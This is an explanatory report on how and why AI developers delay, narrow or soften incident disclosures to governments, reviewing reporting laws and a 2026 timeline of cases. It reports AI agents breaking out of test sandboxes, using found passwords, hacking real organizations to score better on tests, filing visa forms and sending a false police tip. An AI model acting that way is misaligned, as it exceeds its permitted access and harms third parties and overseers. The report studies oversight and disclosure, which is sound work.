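# Why AI developers might delay, narrow or shade disclosures to government

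## What governments ask AI developers to disclose, and the ways a disclosure can fall short

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually learn of a dangerous capability or an accident before any government does, and they often decide what to report, when and in what words. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some events, and the White House also demanded reports in October 2026. Candor can harm a company, which gives it a motive to report late, report little or use reassuring language. Whether a developer's silence is a failure of candor depends first on what it was required to disclose.

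### Why the developer knows first

The gap between what a developer knows and what outsiders know is widest for models that only the developer can use. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and the models they use internally to be usually more capable than those they sell. Staff may run these models with fewer safeguards, because safeguards interfere with tests of a model's full capabilities. If developers use AI to speed up their own AI research, this gap could grow further.

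Governments have limited means of closing that gap themselves. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November 2026 article in the Slovenian daily Delo, reports that the main American testing body, a center in the Commerce Department, has a budget of $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, though British developers released only one notable model in 2025, while American developers released 59.

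### What a government may ask for

Officials can ask a developer for incident reports, capability test results, assessments of internal use, and answers to formal requests.

An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that a defined kind of event has happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large developers, separates such reports from voluntary information sharing, such as briefing an agency on a new capability or on early findings from a company's own testing. In practice, incident reporting differs because the developer has to make the initial decision about whether an event meets the definition.

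Results of capability tests show what a model could do in areas such as cyberattacks or pathogen design, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In the United States, developers share these results voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2025 that Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than the company's second level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" relevant information about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

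Assessments of internal use cover how a developer uses its own models, including unreleased ones. Some state laws already provide for these assessments, but Arnold and Llerena object that some of these laws also restrict the state from sharing the contents, even with federal officials who could act on them.

In a formal information request, the government asks and the company answers. In October 2026 the European Commission was dissatisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about accidents in their testing, and asked both for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. Such a request can produce far more information than an incident report, but officials need to know that there is something to ask about.

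### Delay, narrowing and shading

In a hypothetical case, engineers at a frontier developer discover on 1 March that an unreleased coding agent has left its test environment and logged in to a supplier's server with a password it found in a file. By 5 March they know that the agent did this three times and that a second model did it once. In an internal memo, they write that the next, stronger model is likely to do it again.

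**Delay** means telling the government later than the developer could have. If the company first notifies the authorities on 30 April, it has delayed by eight weeks, whether it was investigating during that time or hoping the problem would go away.

**Narrowing** means reporting fewer events, facts or models than the recipient would want to know. Suppose the company writes on 6 March but describes only one login by one model. Every word may be true, but the officials still do not learn that the behavior recurred or that two models showed it.

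**Shading** means reporting the facts so that the risk looks smaller than the developer believes it is. Now the company reports all four logins on 6 March but calls them a configuration fault, since fixed, of no wider significance, even though its own engineers expect the next model to do the same. Shading is hard to prove from outside because it depends on what the developer believed, which usually only internal documents record.

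None of these definitions requires bad faith or a breach of law. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports, and an eight-week wait might well lead to a better one. For cases where fast reporting would interfere with containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a bare notice at once and a thorough report after the event is over. Under such a rule, a developer could no longer cite an unfinished investigation as a reason for saying nothing.

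The costs that a developer may fear from candor are of several kinds:

- A report can expose trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret.
- A journalist or a competitor can file a freedom-of-information request, a legal demand by a member of the public for records that a government holds.
- Officials, contractors or hackers may leak the report to rivals.
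- The government may respond with restrictions, for instance by holding up a release.
- In the extreme case it may take control of the model or of the company.
- Regulators and injured parties may use the report as evidence when they seek penalties or damages.

The Frontier ModelForum says in a brief that fear of regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability quickly erodes voluntary sharing. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the brief is good evidence that developers have these fears, or want to appear to have them, but weak evidence that the fears are justified.

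### The duties in force, and those of doubtful force

No US federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous model behavior. In September 2026, CNA, the Singapore news outlet, reviewed the more general rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. Neither rule covers most of the incidents so far. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing only in October 2026, and most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*. Several bills in Congress would add incident reporting, but none had become law by late November, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging American rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

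The specific duties, as they stood in early December 2026, were these:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53, urgent cases | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | Law enforcement | Law, in force since January 2026 |
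| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Law; the Commission has had supervisory powers since August 2026 |
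| EU code of practice | Serious incident, graded by severity | 2 to 15 days, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | As under Article 55 | Voluntary to sign; spells out how signatories meet the law |
| Super Intelligence Force demand, 9 October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal government | Unclear force |

The deadlines for the three states come from Fischer and Presta. A California State Assembly committee analysis names law enforcement as the recipient of the state's 24-hour report. The wording of Article 55 comes from *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal on the Commission's template for such reports. The Commission states there that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which addresses one of the fears above. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the timetable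 in the code of practice.

The White House demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The force issued its statement after Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarizes the statement as saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the force presented this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The same account adds that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or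 penalty.

Officials' later statements cast doubt on whether a legal duty exists. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton cited the visa episode to explain why the force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting was not already mandatory. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* records that on 4 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whom the force put in charge of designing a reporting process, promised that it would publish the laws that apply to AI labs "in the next week or two". At another meeting that month, the force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting, while Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with them. That account comes from an anonymous official, via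 Bloomberg and Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Delo's article adds that the force is not a regulatory body.

Two other federal documents are plainly voluntary. One, published by three federal agencies in mid-October, sets out practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. The other, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, commits them to find and fix safety problems, but Delo's article notes that it includes no duty to notify regulators and no deadline. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that in early December the companies promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene an oversight committee by 31 January 2027. Australia's government has agreed to consider mandatory notification, according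 to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion a critical safety incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Without being told to, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get a better result on the test.

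To a lay reader this is surely an incident. The three state laws, however, define a critical safety incident in the same four limbs:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The threshold for catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
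3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Limbs 1 to 3 all require actual harm. California's legislators chose this requirement. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* describes how they narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases involving physical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only limb 4 could apply.

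Arnold and Llerena take its elements one at a time. On deception, the agents got past their restrictions and tried to finish the test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public record did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about evaluations is arguably met, since OpenAI had designed its test to elicit offensive skill on a set task in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish is catastrophic risk. Skill at autonomous hacking makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most gains in capability, and a break-in with modest losses falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

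They conclude only that coverage is unclear, but the agency that would have received the report has since said the hack was not covered. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An official's statement does not bind a court, but a developer deciding whether to file would reasonably give it weight.

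Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that the test is circular. A report is meant to prompt an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the event signals a greater danger, until somebody has investigated. Even when an event is reportable, the report must include little more than a date and a brief summary, so a developer could comply fully and still leave out most of what officials would want to know.

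GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, arguing that broad reporting triggers bury serious reports among trivial ones. That concern is fair for false alarms and minor anomalies, but it applies much less to intrusions into another company's servers, which are rare and serious enough that an agency would want to read about each one.

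### Was it a serious incident in the EU?

European law uses a different term, "serious incident", and whether the intrusion qualifies depends partly on its severity. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Act counts death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property as serious incidents. The intrusion arguably falls outside that list. Commission guidance would include it, because it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

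The other part concerns timing, because the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to these accidents, while a Commission official thinks it can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Both readings have some merit, since OpenAI meant to run a closed test but the test led to an attack on a real company.

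OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so nobody has had to settle the question. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation; Hardwareluxx, more cautiously, describes requests for information, with no finding of a breach. The same uncertainty applies to a later incident known as "RubyGems", on which the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The headline presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before the duty applies.

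Developers can lawfully stay silent about some accidents. California's emergency office read the state's law as not requiring a report on the best-known AI accident of 2026, and the reporting duties in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. A developer that kept quiet about a similar escape might have left officials badly informed without breaking any rule. Calling that silence concealment requires further evidence, either that a duty clearly covered the event or that the company knew something important and chose to keep it from the officials it was dealing with.

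## How long developers took to report the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had entered or misused other organizations' computer systems during training or testing. Four dates matter in each case: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told the affected organization or a government, and when the public learned of it. The time between the event and its discovery depends largely on how closely a company monitors its models. A company cannot report what it does not know, so only the time between discovery and notification can count as delay.

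| Case | Event | Developer found it | Told the affected party or a government | Public | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | 54 days at most | 29 days at least |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 7–9 days | 1 day at most |
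| Google, three companies | May | Late July at the latest | No date given | 18 September | 3 months at most | Unknown |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic, a fourth organization | January | August | No date given | 9 September | 6–8 months | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |
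| Anthropic, US visa forms | One in May 2026, 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 3 weeks to 14 months | 8–17 days |

Several gaps are ranges because the sources give only a month or a phrase such as "late September". The Medicare dates follow Australian time.

According to the developers' own dates, they took longer to discover an incident than to report it after discovery in every case where both times are known. Much of the delay that angered officials in 2026 therefore came from slow discovery. The Medicare breach is the clearest case of slow reporting, because OpenAI had a written record of it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

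### One attack led to the discovery of the others

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

One day is fast, but OpenAI had good reason not to stay silent. The victim had already made the attack public, and anyone investigating it might have traced it to OpenAI. The company had also missed an earlier warning. Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI admits in its report that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorization in late May. Nobody escalated the observation. Counting from that first sign, discovery took about eight weeks longer, although the team saw a symptom in May and the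 attack had not yet happened.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing test transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organizations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments the models had been using. It published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of the three. The two it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

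This is the best example of prompt reporting in the record. Anthropic told organizations about break-ins that they had not detected, three days after finding them and before it had the full story. Reporting so quickly made its first account less complete. According to SecurityWeek, the first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organization. That batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic published the new case on 9 September and said that a wider search of 481 million transcripts had found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The early warning still seems worth a correction six weeks later, since the two organizations that Anthropic had reached could start repairs in July.

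Anthropic also had its own reasons to move quickly. Irregular worked for several developers, so the story was unlikely to stay private for long. By publishing first, Anthropic could explain how its cases differed from OpenAI's, and it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. These motives don't make the disclosure less useful to the organizations that received it. Casar was more critical of the months before 23 July, writing that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

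OpenAI was meanwhile reviewing its old training and testing runs, and in August that review uncovered the Medicare breach. So a single public incident led, directly or through another company's review, to the discovery of most of the cases in the table. One developer's disclosure showed the others what to look for, but the disclosing company gets little of that benefit.

### The false police tip and the visa forms

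Anthropic widened its review after July. According to a statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic looked first for events as serious as the earlier break-ins, then for milder ones in which a model had used real websites in ways the company had not intended. This order helps explain why two cases with little practical effect surfaced only in late September.

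In the first incident, a Claude model that was practicing tasks on randomly selected webpages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The department marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), an Associated Press report, says officers did not know that an AI model had written the tip until Anthropic told them. Based on the dates in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police, 81 days in all. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable.

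The second case concerns the 20 incomplete visa applications that led to the White House's reporting demand. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on Thursday 8 October and published its report the following evening. The department processed none of the applications.

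Sources disagree on the year of the larger batch. PJ Media puts 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, puts both months in 2026. Curi and colleagues, who cite a State Department official, give the months without a year. Depending on the year, the August forms went unnoticed for either a few weeks or more than a year. The year does not affect how long Anthropic then took to report them, which was between 8 and 17 days if "late September" means after the 20th.

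No rule clearly required either notice, and the agencies might never have linked either event to an AI company. But both notices were slower than the July ones. On 6 October Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that his company would have reported a breach like OpenAI's "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic had by then known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week, and it told the police the next day. Orr's standard was stricter than his company's practice that week, although nine days may count as "a matter of days" and a form in a spam folder is less urgent than a break-in.

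### When Google knew

Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems in May, during tests run by the same contractor. The public learned of this on 18 September, when Google confirmed a story in The Wall Street Journal. Sources disagree on how long Google had known. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) claims in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* and Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

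Anthropic's chronology narrows the range. The company wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the faulty test setup until Anthropic's review, and that it notified Irregular on 27 July. If so, Irregular could not have warned Google before that date, and between 49 and 53 days passed from the warning to the public confirmation. "Months" would then exaggerate the delay unless it is counted from May, when Google may not have known about the problem.

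But Google could have noticed the intrusions in its own logs before Irregular called. Google said it didn't need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This could mean only that the models stopped on their own, as Google says they did, or it could mean that staff saw the intrusions at the time. The evidence suggests that Google knew by late July but doesn't show whether it knew earlier.

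A developer that has said nothing publicly may still have told those affected. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, but neither statement includes a date. Google may have reported privately within days of learning about the intrusions, or it may have waited until September. Its case was the last of the four linked to Irregular to become public, after those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and it came out through the press.

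### The Medicare breach, day by day

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In late November, at a senator's request, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the following sequence from these messages.

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia: An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, without the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
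- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- 1 September: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia.
- 10 September, 2:42 a.m.: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day.
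- 11 September, 2:12 p.m.: The agency's cybersecurity team found the email in its daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 14 September: After a weekend, the team began checking whether the reported weakness was real, and its head gave other technology executives a first warning.
- 15 September: The team confirmed the weakness. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian.
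- 19 September: Nine days had passed since the email by the time the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.
- 22 September: Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time, Bot Mutiny adds.
- 24 September: By now the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had made the breach public.

The email notice came 83 days after the breach, using either American or Australian dates for both events. Press accounts give 84 days because they count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. About 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI made its internal record, and 29 passed between the record and the email.

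The Australian government was mainly responsible for the next nine days of delay. Services Australia left OpenAI's message in a queue for tips from the public, and took 12 days to accept the offer of further details. OpenAI contributed to the delay by writing to that address, since a call to a senior official would probably have reached the right people sooner. In the tabled messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to, so officials too had an interest in controlling when the news came out.

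Services Australia was one of at least four bodies affected. In its apology of 29 September, OpenAI also named the national health institute, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

### Why OpenAI waited four weeks

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that question at the inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologized and said that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He said it had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reports him saying that the situation was new to the company, which had since learned that it is better to give notice with partial information. OpenAI's written account,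 as summarized by Bot Mutiny, similarly says that the company had meant to send a detailed report once its investigation was complete.

The workload makes Kwon's explanation believable. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organizations worldwide. A security team with that many events to sort may not know for some time which are serious. Someone also had to establish the findings in the email before it was sent, such as the lack of evidence that the agent had read patient records.

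Kwon's explanation gives no reason why the inquiry had to come before the notice. Services Australia ran the portal and could inspect it from the inside, so contacting the agency early would have been one way to learn more. The agency's team could still confirm the weakness on 15 September, which suggests that waiting left the portal exposed throughout the four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the problem and the agency did not. The eventual notice was only five paragraphs long and may not have been accurate. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese article based on secondhand reports, lists login credentials among the data retrieved, while OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to any. Because the article is a repost, its claim about credentials needs better confirmation.

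Fear of exposure would explain some details that the official explanation leaves out. The email went to a low-level inbox, and the company's legal team helped to draft it, according to Antena 3, although lawyers at any large company would probably review a notice to a foreign government. The breach also came to light when OpenAI was already under heavy criticism over Hugging Face. Altman met Marles 20 days after the internal record, but this is evidence of concealment only if Altman knew about the breach by then, and a security team's record does not prove that he did.

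The strongest evidence against concealment is that OpenAI sent the email at all. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might not have been discovered without it, so a company determined to hide the breach would have had a fair chance of succeeding by staying silent. This rules out a plan to hide the breach permanently, but OpenAI may still have wanted to delay an unpleasant conversation or to have it as quietly as possible.

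The lack of a clear duty to report may also explain the delay. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents, so no deadline forced OpenAI to choose between speed and completeness. This must have made waiting easier, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had no clear duty to report in July either and gave notice within three days. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome a mandatory scheme.

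OpenAI might also not have known whom to contact. Outsiders normally report weaknesses to an inbox for security tips, and Kwon conceded that the company needed to use "all the right channels" in future. But lacking a contact would explain the slow response after 10 September better than the four weeks before it. OpenAI's chief executive was meeting the deputy prime minister and could have asked him whom to write to.

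Kwon's account and the absence of a deadline are enough to explain the delay. Fear of exposure is also a plausible factor, but the available documents neither establish it nor rule it out, because they come from the Australian government's side and OpenAI made the relevant decisions internally between 12 August and 10 September. Internal messages from those weeks could show whether engineers were still finding new facts or whether a finished draft was waiting for approval.

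### Private notices that became public

OpenAI sent its email privately to one agency, but within three weeks Australian ministers had released it, and newspapers were quoting it and remarking that it signed off with "Best". Kwon later told the inquiry that he did not think OpenAI staff had used AI to write the email, but that he would check. A few days after that, Guardian Australia reported that they had used AI to write parts of it, according to Antena 3. The documents tabled in November also made much of the surrounding correspondence public.

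Something similar happened to Anthropic. Its October report did not name the affected organizations, at the request of some of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia police then identified themselves in a press release, and the State Department confirmed the visa applications to reporters.

In both cases the recipient decided how much the public would learn. A developer that has seen this happen will write its next private notice assuming that journalists will read it. It may be more careful about accuracy, or it may bring in lawyers earlier, say less and wait longer to report.

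### The 2023 breach that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI had kept a security failure from the government once before. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal online forum where employees discussed the company's technology and stole details about its designs, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times (*A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, 2024) that executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was a private individual without known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from the press about 15 months later.

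In this case an outsider stole from the developer and no AI model acted on its own, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a rogue agent. It is useful because the reasons for silence are on record, which is rare. The executives decided for themselves that the breach posed no threat to national security, and federal investigators had no chance to check whether they were right about the hacker.

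### What the dates leave out

The table can include only incidents that became public. In several of the 2026 cases, the affected party knew nothing until the developer wrote to it. Two of the organizations in Anthropic's July report had noticed no intrusion, and the Philadelphia police had a false tip in a spam folder. Had the developers said nothing, these incidents would probably be missing from the record and would not have raised the average reporting time. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic has more rows in the table than Google, but this could reflect more incidents, a more thorough search or more willingness to publish.

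The known cases are also a small part of what the developers have found. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations, and most of those notices have no public dates. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized environment, and whether the company had told any government body, affected party or the public about those events. Anthropic's reply of 24 August did not address the question, according to his follow-up letter.

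Outsiders can supply a little of this information. Transluce, a research lab, recorded a failed attack on a US Education Department website by agents it presumed were OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg. METR may find more, because its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it.

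Even a complete set of dates would not show why a company waited. A gap of 29 days could mean that engineers were working through a backlog, that lawyers were rewriting a draft, or that an executive hoped to delay the report until after a meeting with a minister. Short gaps are just as ambiguous. OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack within a day, but only after the victim had gone public.

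## How reports to regulators leave things out or soften them

A developer can meet every reporting deadline and still mislead officials, because it chooses which facts to include and how to word them. Companies in other industries have long done this.

### Four ways of managing damaging information

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* describes four types of practice that keep outsiders from understanding a risk, illustrating each with well-known cases from the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries. AI developers could do something similar for each type.

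Information generation covers what research a company does and how it does it. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up a research committee, and much of the research it funded had little to do with whether smoking causes cancer. An AI developer could choose not to run a test. If nobody checks whether a model can help design a pathogen, the company can truthfully tell officials that it has no evidence of such an ability.

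Information visibility is about who sees a finding, inside and outside the company. In 1981 DuPont learned that a chemical used to make Teflon had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The US Environmental Protection Agency later accused the company of withholding this finding, and DuPont settled the agency's claims in 2005 for $16.5 million. At an AI company, engineers might discuss a worrying result on a call and never write it down, so the colleague drafting the report to the government doesn't find it.

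A company can disclose evidence and still influence how people interpret it. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Merck's painkiller Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older drug. Merck attributed the difference to the older drug protecting the heart. In 2001, American drug regulators warned the company that this was only a hypothesis, and that Merck had played down the possibility that Vioxx was causing the heart attacks. Similarly, an AI developer could run five tests of a model's hacking ability and dismiss the highest score as a quirk of the setup, or report only the lowest score.

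Information acknowledgment is whether a company admits a risk at all. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. An AI developer is more likely to describe a risk mildly than to deny it. For example, it might write "we observed unexpected network activity during an evaluation" instead of "the model broke out of its sandbox".

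Selective testing and mild wording shade a disclosure, and leaving a result unrecorded narrows it. Skipping a test is harder to deal with, because a duty to report honestly does not help when the developer has no result to delay, leave out or soften. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include mandatory experiments, which would directly address skipped tests.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The best-documented partial disclosure by an AI company to a regulator involves Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

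The human driver fled, and early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident. "We are drowning," one Cruise executive wrote about the headlines. Executives had a video that proved the reports wrong, and they spent the night discussing how to use it.

Cruise and GM later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. Cruise published the report (Cruise, 2024) and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Readers can use it to compare, almost hour by hour, what the staff knew with what the company reported.

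A Cruise engineer posted in the company's crisis channel at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, knew about the dragging before the meetings. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, the internet connection was poor. The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

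Accounts of the meeting at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) conflict. DMV officials say the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who clearly remembered the meeting thought they had played the whole video, and a forensic review could not settle the matter. Two employees, both passing on someone else's account, told the lawyers that a colleague who attended had been relieved that the officials did not notice the dragging.

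That afternoon Cruise showed the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and this time it played properly. They noticed the second movement at once and asked whether the car had driven on with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. That answer is good evidence that the staff had no general plan to lie. The weakness of their approach was that officials learned of the dragging only if they spotted it themselves.

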